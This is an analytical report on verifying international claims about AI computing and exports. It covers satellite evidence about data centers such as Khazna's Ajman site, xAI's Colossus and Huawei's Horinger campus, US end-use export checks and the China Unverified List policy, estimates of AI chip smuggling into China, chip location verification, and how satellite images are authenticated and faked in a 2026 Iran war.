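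On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site, so Khazna would have had to finish both the foundations and the steel in 18 days. In images from 28 May and 10 June, the most visible work is still laying what are probably concrete slabs. The metal frames appear nearly complete only in August, when part of the eastern foundation is still exposed.

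These images make it very unlikely that the whole building's frame was standing in April. They do not quite show that Khazna's statement was false, because the company did not define "steel structures". The Federation acknowledges that the phrase could refer to something other than the frames in the August image, perhaps parts that had not yet reached the site. Satellite images cannot settle what Khazna meant, but the company could have done so by publishing a dated photograph of the finished steel.

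The Federation suggests that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule. That is a guess about motives, and the same April update contains some evidence against it. The update put completion of the "initial project phase" in December 2026, but Khazna had originally promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025. A company trying to hide a delay would hardly have announced a later date in the same statement.

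For governments trying to avoid disputes, the main lesson is to word promises in terms of things satellites can see. If a government promises to stop "construction" at a data center and an image then shows a crane, the two sides will argue about whether fitting out a finished hall counts. A promise to install no more cooling units would be much easier to check by satellite.

### The gas turbines at Colossus

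At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the number of gas turbines was clear and the dispute was about the law. xAI opened the site in the summer of 2024 and powered it partly with the turbines. Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, showed 35 of them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite could also have been used to count them.

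A photograph of a turbine does not prove that it is running, so the Law Center used a thermal camera. In April 2025 it released images showing that more than 30 turbines had been operating, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

The Federation writes that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and exceeded them, but the county's records do not fit this account. The Shelby County Health Department had no construction or operating permit applications for the address on 1 August 2024, according to its answer to a records request, quoted in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). That answer covers only the period before August, but Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that xAI had started running the turbines without first applying for a permit, and that the department was still considering its application.

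The department issued a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The accusation in the spring of 2025 was that xAI had 35 turbines and no permit. The Federation compares those 35 with the limit of 15, which did not yet exist at the time.

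Officials said that an exemption allowed xAI to run the turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, a defence that did not depend on how many turbines there were. A lawyer for the Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. The county also relied on a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that appealed against the permit with other groups. The NAACP argued that this exemption is meant for things like construction equipment. xAI told Fortune that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously, and described the turbines as temporary power generation.

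Images could test only the claim about the 364 days, since a series of dated pictures would show when each turbine arrived. The other claims depend on how the regulations are read. Floodlight reports that longstanding US Environmental Protection Agency policy did require permits for such turbines, which considerably weakens the county's position.

People even disagreed about what the 15 permitted turbines were for. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported xAI, called them a secondary emergency backup. The NAACP pointed out that the permit allowed xAI to run them 24 hours a day. The Federation classifies the turbines as main power because of their size and shape, but size and shape do not show how often xAI meant to use them. Thermal images taken over several weeks could have shown whether the turbines ran constantly or only when the grid failed.

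By 19 October 2025 the Federation counted 12 turbines on the site. It concludes that xAI was keeping to its permit and had responded to complaints. The first conclusion is reasonable for that day, at least for the number of turbines. The image does not establish the second. The local utility expected to supply another 150 MW from the grid that autumn, so xAI may have removed some turbines because it needed them less.

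### Chips, users and purposes

Colossus, one of the best-documented data centers in the world, has since changed users, but satellite images did not show it. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus, and Epoch AI assumes that it had started by 1 June. An image from 15 June shows no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Outsiders knew about the new user because the companies announced it.

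Huawei's Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to the kind of site a government might dispute. Epoch AI has tracked it building by building. It judged the first building operational in June 2025 because construction had finished and some cooling fans were turning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the image. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building's towers but not above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building had turning fans and parked cars. Epoch estimates that the whole campus has 170 MW of IT power.

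The evidence that the buildings are operating is good. The figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents is less certain because it assumes that the halls contain Huawei's own Ascend chips. There is no sign that they contain anything else, but the satellite images would look the same if Huawei had filled the halls with diverted Nvidia B200s, as another government might allege. Each B200 would need 2.07 kilowatts, so 170 MW could power about 82,000 of them. That would provide some 208,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the original estimate.

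Satellite images do not show how full the racks are. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in the next building at Horinger by multiplying 100,000, the number the building can reportedly support, by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for data centers in the area. Full racks may also be idle part of the time. Epoch estimates that the sites in its database use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

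In satellite images taken before the roof goes on, analysts can sometimes tell from the foundations where the racks will stand. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using this to estimate how many rows there will be. The estimate gives a rough maximum for the number of chips but does not reveal their type.

Telling military use from civilian use is even harder. A chip consumes power and gives off heat whether it is analyzing radar data for an air force or answering customers' questions, and one hall can do both on the same day. Satellites can show fences and guarded entrances, but commercial data centers have them too. Ownership is also an unreliable guide, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from other firms and often keep the arrangements secret. To show what a particular site is used for, an accuser would need contracts, intercepted messages, a witness or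 an inspection.

### The sceptics' case

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation's summary of their view, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power is being used.

The Federation concedes that satellite images cannot show chips, but says they are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* goes further. It claims that operators can hardly hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating, and that with the help of permits and hardware specifications, Epoch can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

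The results since 2024 mostly favour Epoch on power. An error of 40% is large by engineering standards, but small enough for a government to tell whether a rival has one giant data center or ten. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about the type of chip, since even Epoch infers it from purchase records. The estimated number of chips depends on both power and chip type, so it is only as reliable as the guess about the type.

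The disagreement is also partly about what the images are for. Heim and Pilz asked whether satellites could track where computing power is going, while the Federation mostly shows that satellites can check what a company has said about a known site. Ajman and Colossus are good examples of such checks, but the analysts knew both addresses and had public statements to compare with the images. Neither case shows that satellites could find a site its owner had never mentioned.

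### What thermal satellites may add

Thermal infrared images could help fill one of the main gaps in satellite evidence, which is whether installed equipment is running. On 30 March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists describes this resolution as uniquely high for this type of satellite, and expects that it could show heat from the roofs and walls of data halls, from chillers and from substations.

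In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. According to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company said that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which sections of the campus were active and which were dormant. It also said that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

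These claims come from a company that sells the images. SatVu called its Rockdale image "near-real-time", but it was probably more than two years old. The company's first satellite failed in December 2023, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concludes that the image most likely dates from that year. Seeing that a chiller is warm also does not establish how many megawatts of heat it is removing, and SatVu's description of the image covers only the warmth.

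Still, the Memphis case suggests how useful such a satellite could be. The Law Center needed an aircraft to photograph the site and a thermal camera to show the turbines were running. No foreign group could fly an aircraft over a disputed data center in China or Russia, but a satellite can pass over it. If its images are as good as SatVu says, they could show whether a hall a government says is empty is giving off heat.

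In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers, because the heat of so many chips is difficult to mask. They also suggest that governments could estimate how much computing a site has done from its energy use, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Heat would not identify the kind of computing. Rockdale was mining bitcoin, and a hall of AI chips drawing the same power would give off just as much heat.

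These methods work best on very large sites and may miss computing facilities that are small, dispersed or underground. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking the chips themselves, starting from the few factories that can make them, and using data center monitoring as a supplement. The paper adds that most data centers contain no AI chips, so much of the effort of searching for suspicious buildings would be wasted on the wrong ones.

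## Checking where exported weapons and chips end up

End-use checks can reveal some facts that satellite images do not. An inspector inside a data hall can read the serial numbers on the chips and ask who is renting them. But inspectors visit only a tiny share of exported goods, and only with the host government's permission.

### The steps of an end-use check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls American exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. An exporter applies for a licence, names the parties to the sale, and may have to accept conditions, such as keeping the goods at one address.

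The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can carry out a pre-license check to find out whether a buyer is what it claims to be, but it seldom does. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 of them came before shipment.

The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how they work. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky exports. They try to get the invoice and shipping documents from the exporter, and they notify the foreign government or company of the visit. An officer then visits the site to check whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as the licence allows.

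BIS gives each check one of three ratings. The last column shows the results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is complying | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open a preliminary investigation | 38 |
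| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List | 94 |

Unverified checks were more than twice as common as unfavorable ones. A check can go unverified because the company refuses to cooperate, or because the officer cannot find the company or work out what happened to the goods.

BIS often followed up on its checks late or not at all. It opened no investigation after seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. It never put the parties on the watch list after 15 of the 94 unverified checks, and it took more than a year to do so after another 23.

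BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 but never carried out 23 of the checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Those 23 checks covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The auditors blamed poor supervision at BIS, whose managers learned of the missing checks from the audit. BIS accepted both recommendations but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. A gap in the American records therefore does not show that China refused a visit.

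Part of the problem is that few officers do the checks. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them in fiscal year 2025. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the number of these officers at 11, in nine locations, around the time BIS first sent officers to Finland and Taiwan. If there were still 11 in 2025, each made an average of roughly 147 checks that year. For some checks, BIS relies on the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, which audits for Congress, warned that neither agency had guidance on how to keep the conflicting duties of promoting exports and checking them separate.

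### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Officials can check a buyer before granting the licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that more than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable. In 2025 the share was less than a third.

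Officials concentrate their checks on American arms sales that already look suspicious, and an unfavorable result can mean something less serious than diversion. Unfavorable results in a third of checks therefore do not mean that buyers divert a third of American arms exports.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government itself transfers to other governments. US officials posted abroad inspect the most sensitive items, such as night-vision devices. The programme also uses seals. Such checks can improve even during a war. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded monitoring.

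It is less clear what happens when officials find a problem. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the known incidents, it could not show that it had decided whether they met the legal test for reporting. Pentagon staff overseas told GAO they used "professional judgment" to decide what to pass on. Most of these cases concern friendly governments, so the number of public accusations against a country partly depends on how willing Washington is to make them.

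### How many checks are enough

The formula for random satellite pictures of missile silos also works for random visits. If buyers have diverted a fraction f of all exported items and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one diverted item is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If buyers have diverted 5% of the items, 20 checks have a 0.64 probability of finding at least one diverted item, and 59 checks have a 0.95 probability. If they have diverted only one item in a thousand, inspectors would need 2,995 checks to reach 0.95.

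The formula does not include the total number of items, so 59 checks work about as well for a million items as for 10,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Checking a low percentage of exports is therefore not a problem in itself if the aim is to find out whether diversion is happening. If buyers in China and Hong Kong had diverted one export in 200, 642 random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one case. The inspector general's auditors complain that BIS checks less than 1% of exports, and that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat.

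The checks would have done very little to stop diversion, however. Companies made about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in those five years. If one in 200 was diverted, that is about 47,000 exports, and inspectors could have expected to find three of them.

The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every violation they see. In 2004 GAO found that officials on these visits frequently did not check the licence conditions and often lacked the technical training to do so, according to a summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they see, f falls from 5% to an effective 2.5%. Then 59 checks have a 0.78 chance of detecting at least one violation, and 119 are needed for a 0.95 chance.

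BIS checks shipments that look risky rather than a random sample. This should turn up more violations per visit, but it makes it impossible to work out from the results how common diversion is. Its specialists also differed in how they chose shipments. One searched exports from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years.

Sampling fails completely if the host chooses what inspectors see. Suppose a company imported 1,000 servers and secretly resold 50. If inspectors pick 59 serial numbers at random from the import records and ask to see those machines, they have about a 95% chance of asking for a missing one. If the company picks the servers instead, that chance is zero, even if it shows them 900, because it still has 950. New START's inspectors avoided this problem by picking the missile themselves.

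If a government can postpone or refuse visits to particular companies, inspectors can sample only the companies it is willing to show them. This has the same effect as letting the government choose which servers they inspect.

### China's control over the visits

For years, China limited American access to places where dual-use goods had gone, and GAO's 2004 review named it the most notable of the countries that did so. In April 2004, the two governments agreed on procedures for the visits and on a way to discuss disagreements about them. USINFO (2004), an American government news service, reported that the agreement allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections. Verification would also benefit China by making a number of Chinese companies eligible for more licensed exports. By October, visits had become more routine, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports,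 Official Says* (2004).

The arrangement still depended on China's cooperation. By October 2022, the Chinese government had allowed no checks for more than two years, according to *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023). Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at BIS, had written the policy intended to change this.

The policy, announced on 7 October 2022, has two steps. If a government does not allow a check within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. Once the company is listed, it must give exporters a signed statement before they ship controlled goods to it, and they can no longer use licence exceptions for those shipments. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. After that move, exporters need a licence for the goods specified in the listing, and the US government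 may refuse it. A committee of several departments still has to approve each Entity List decision.

A company can therefore go from no restrictions to the Entity List in little more than four months without any evidence that it diverted anything. According to the law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS openly acknowledges in the rule that this can happen through circumstances outside the company's control. That is harsh on an honest company with an uncooperative government. The argument for the rule is that the United States cannot easily punish a ministry for refusing a visit, but companies that lose American supplies have a strong reason to complain to the ministry.

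They seem to have done something like that. That November, Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were asking American officials for checks. On 6 December Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said that China's commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He added that he had seen such changes of attitude before, and that success would depend on how long this one lasted.

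BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, 2023) and more than 130 in the first year. In August 2023, it removed 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after successful checks (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List*, 2023). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the decision, saying it showed that the two countries could address specific concerns through communication based on "mutual respect" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List*, 2023).

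American officials credit the threat of the Entity List for China's greater cooperation with checks, but China's lockdowns ended at about the same time. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement to the end of the lockdowns. The timing favours the American explanation, at least for the start of the change. Companies were already asking for checks in November 2022, and Estevez described the ministry's new attitude the day before China dropped most of its lockdown rules. Shepardson reports that BIS removed 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022, when China still had quarantine at its borders. Reopening probably contributed to the much larger number of visits in 2023.

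The same threat did not work on Russia. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russian companies had already lost most legal access to American technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so they had little left to lose by not cooperating.

How well Chinese cooperation has lasted is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks in fiscal year 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. These figures don't show how many of the checks China allowed. In April 2025 BIS added five parties in China to the Unverified List and removed three, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List*.

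### The arms in Darfur

An exporting country can also trace its goods after somebody finds them in the wrong place. This happened in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of arming the RSF through Chad, which would violate a UN arms embargo on Darfur. The UAE denies supplying weapons to either side.

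The early evidence was about flights to Amdjarass, an airfield in eastern Chad. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts described as "credible" the accusation that planes were bringing weapons there for the RSF several times a week. The UAE told the panel that 122 flights had delivered humanitarian aid. Flight records and satellite images cannot settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the planes landed and the images do not show what was in the crates.

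Serial numbers are better evidence than cargo flights, which a state can describe as humanitarian, because they can link a seized weapon to a recorded export. In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's army seized an RSF supply convoy in North Darfur that contained Bulgarian mortar rounds. Bulgaria told the UN experts that it had exported rounds with the same serial numbers to the UAE in 2019 and that nobody had asked its permission to re-export them. The serial numbers do not show who moved the rounds after that export or whether the Emirati government knew. Because one side in the war made the seizure, investigators also need to confirm independently where the rounds were found.

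In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. For the howitzers, it argued that the UAE was the only country known to have bought that model from China. An Emirati official replied that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade and that it was wrong to say only one country had acquired it. This reply is better than the one about aid flights, because public records of arms sales are incomplete. The UAE could have strengthened it by naming another buyer.

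The UAE has also defended itself by saying that a UN panel report published in April 2025 contained no substantiated evidence against it. Sudan had taken the UAE to the International Court of Justice, accusing it of complicity in genocide. On 5 May 2025 the court removed the case from its list because the UAE had rejected the court's jurisdiction over such disputes when it joined the Genocide Convention. The judges did not rule on whether the UAE had sent any weapons, but Emirati officials presented the decision as proof that the accusation was baseless.

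### How many chips reached China

AI chips are harder to trace than weapons because investigators cannot recover them from battlefields. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent.

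Epoch estimates how much computing power has been smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second starts with the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. Because every input is uncertain, Epoch repeats the calculations many times with randomly drawn values and looks at the spread of the results.

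| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch's main text puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, although a footnote gives 60% as the upper figure. If 200,000 of the publicly alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but provide little evidence about chip smuggling.

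The resale method has an equally uncertain input. Epoch assumes that a typical seller handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, a range it took from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The two methods give similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share some of the same cases. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which is a little too strong because its own interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

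Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. In one, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment explicitly traces about $510 million worth to China. Prosecutors also say that the company buying the servers could not store or use so many. An inspector visiting the company could have noticed this.

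The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch relies on reporting by Bloomberg, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they would add about 111,000 H100-equivalents to the total.

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. The gap does not prove them wrong, because some of the processors could have been in storage, in transit, or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch's estimate for Megaspeed goes as low as zero to allow for this. But 50,000 processors are worth well over a billion dollars, and a company that owns them should be able to say where they are. A list of serial numbers and locations, with a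 random sample for inspectors to visit, would settle most of the question.

### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if chips could report their own location. Scher and Thiergart compare location reporting with physical inspections, which governments could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Location reporting needs no access to the building and may reveal only roughly where a chip is, but it requires new chips or an extra processor next to existing chips.

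The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after a time t, the signal has gone there and back, so

distance ≤ 300 km × t / 2, with t in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there takes at least 30 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may be nearby on a bad connection. A chip that has stopped answering may be broken, switched off or in another country. Timing chips' answers would probably be most useful for deciding which sites to visit first.

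The response also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would sign its messages with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. If somebody extracted the key, another device could respond in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart consider better protection against tampering necessary. A rule for new chips also wouldn't cover the chips that Epoch counted, which are already in China.

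In May 2025 American senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. China treats such functions as back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors, and it has argued against remote "kill switches" because hackers could use them too.

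A function that reports a chip's location is different from one that can shut the chip down or copy its data. China's objection is still partly reasonable, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that a sealed processor answering messages from abroad does only what the seller says. An independently tested design that both governments could examine would address much of that concern. China would still have reason to object, because the function would help the United States enforce export controls that China has never accepted.

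## Proving that an image is genuine, and who can withhold it

A satellite picture is a data file that several people have usually handled before the public sees it. An accused state can therefore claim it is a forgery, and occasionally the claim is true. The best rebuttal is a matching picture from a satellite run by an unconnected organisation. Such pictures became harder to get during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, when American companies withheld their pictures of the region.

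### From the satellite to the front page

| Stage | What normally happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | The sensor records brightness as numbers, along with the time | A fault or interference spoils the data |
| Ground station | Software corrects distortions, sharpens the picture and fits it to a map | Someone changes the pixels, or a processing error creates a false detail |
| Archive | The operator files the picture with its time, place and viewing angle | The record has the wrong date or place |
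| Analyst | The analyst crops the picture and labels the objects in it | A label is wrong, or the crop leaves out something important |
| Publication | A newspaper or social media account posts a small copy with a caption | The picture is old, altered or from somewhere else |

A forger would need access to the operator's systems to tamper with the first three stages. The operator always has that access, so a government that operates the system and also makes the accusation could tamper with its own evidence.

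DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that AI tools have made it trivial to add fake damage to a real picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people have little experience of satellite pictures and would probably miss a small change. Brady Africk, an analyst of public sources, said people wrongly assume these pictures are hard to fake because they are complicated to capture.

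### The radar in the wrong country

At the start of the war, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two pictures on X. They supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post got more than 950,000 views.

Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced the "before" picture to Google Maps and found that it shows a US naval base in Bahrain. DW matched it to a Google Earth picture of 10 February 2025, in which even the vehicles are in the same positions. The "after" picture contains buildings that are missing from the first. Google's detection tool found a SynthID watermark, a hidden mark that Google's AI software adds to the images it makes.

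The wrong country and the old date could have been an editor's mistake, but the watermark shows that Google's AI made all or part of the picture. Fact-checkers were lucky that the forger used software that leaves such a mark.

However, Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite pictures show damage there, including to the white dome that appears in the fake pair, although the details differ. Exposing the fake removed one piece of evidence that Iran had succeeded against American bases, but it did not show that the attacks had failed.

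Other fakes contained errors that a careful viewer could find. In a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery, all the explosions were at nearly the same stage because somebody had copied one plume of smoke several times. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* lists the signs AFP's fact-checkers noticed in another fake. The jets were identical and too large for the buildings beside them, and neat circles surrounded the crater.

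Detection software is less reliable than its scores suggest. One program rated the picture of painted aircraft 99.8% likely to be AI-made, and another gave 73% for a picture of burning oil fields with a visible Google Gemini watermark. DW warns that such tools have known false positives. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures, an accused government could cite the results as proof that an honest newspaper had published about five forgeries in every hundred pictures. PolitiFact tells readers to be wary of false claims that an image is AI-made.

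### What signatures and provenance records prove

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file has not changed since a particular organisation issued it. The satellite company first computes a hash of the file, a short number that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. It then combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of file)

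Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the file's hash and check it against the signature. If the two match, the holder of the private key signed that exact file, unless someone has stolen the key.

During the war, signed files would have let readers tell the pictures published by MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, from an impostor's. The company says it has no account on X. Somebody opened one there under its name and posted fakes with its logo. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* nevertheless reports that the company published its pictures on X as well as on Chinese networks.

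A signature doesn't show what the object in an image is. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A company could honestly sign a picture of one of these outlines. A signature also doesn't rule out tampering before the company signed the image. It is of little use for spy satellite images, because the accusing government would be the signer, and nobody doubted that the images came from that government.

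The best place for an operator to sign an image is on the satellite itself, because fewer people have had a chance to change it by then. But software has to correct the raw data before the public sees the image, and any correction changes the hash. A provenance record therefore lists each step with the hash of the file before and after it, and whoever carries out a step signs the entry. An accused state's experts could then trace a newspaper's picture back to the satellite. The record would show that an analyst had cropped the picture, but not whether the crop was misleading. Many genuine pictures have no such record, so its absence is weak evidence of forgery.

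### Original data, shadows and a second satellite

If the accuser releases the original data with the exact time and viewing angle, outsiders can test whether everything fits together. They can calculate from the satellite's orbit whether it was in view of the site at that moment. They can also check how the buildings lean. In a picture taken at an angle θ from the vertical, the top of a tower of height h appears displaced from its base by

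displacement = h × tan θ

In an image taken 25 degrees from vertical, the top of a 20-metre tower appears about 9 metres from its base. Every other upright structure should lean the same way, in proportion to its height. If one leans differently, somebody may have pasted it in. The operator could still invent a complete and consistent set of data, though this would take far more work than altering a picture from the internet.

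Shadows give a separate check on the date. The length L of a shadow depends on the height of the object and the sun's elevation e, its angle above the horizon:

L = h / tan e

At noon, the sun's elevation above the horizon is 90° minus the difference between the site's latitude and the latitude where the sun is directly overhead. In Bahrain, at 26° north, a 20-metre mast casts a noon shadow of about 17 metres on 10 February, 13 metres on 1 March and one metre in late June. An analyst who knew the mast's height could therefore reject a caption that dated a February picture to March. At other times of day, the shadow's direction also helps.

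But shadows repeat every year, so they could not have distinguished 10 February 2025, the true date of the Tehran Times' first picture, from 10 February 2026. A forger who adds damage to a real picture keeps most of its real shadows, so this check is better at detecting old pictures than altered ones.

A second picture from an unrelated provider is usually the strongest evidence, because a forger would have to deceive or control both providers. The Washington Post used this method to check 128 pictures that Iranian news agencies had released of American bases. Its report, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), describes how reporters confirmed each location and then compared the damage with pictures from the European Union's Copernicus satellites and, where available, sharper ones from the American company Planet Labs. They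 verified 109 pictures and found the other 19 comparisons inconclusive. They found no sign of manipulation in any of them.

This is good evidence that most of the pictures were genuine, even though they came from a government that was at war and had an obvious motive to exaggerate. It is weaker evidence for small details, because the European pictures are much less sharp. When the reporters had no sharp picture for comparison, they counted only one damaged structure, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several.

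The comparison also cannot show what Iran chose to leave out. The Post found ten damaged structures that were not in the Iranian pictures. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures, said the attacks were precise, with no random craters from misses. He may be right, but the lack of craters is weak evidence of precision, because a government advertising its successes would be unlikely to publish pictures of its misses.

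### How the pictures of the region disappeared

Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 6 March, a week into the Iran war, the company began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. A few days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. Planet said at the time that this was its own decision and that no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

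On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the area indefinitely. Planet applied the policy to all pictures since 9 March and said it would release them case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet's main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was following its own longstanding rules. This conflicts with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every provider. The Pentagon would not comment. Whatever their reasons, five American providers cut off sharp pictures of Iran and its neighbours for customers who regularly publish them, according to Koettl's *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*.

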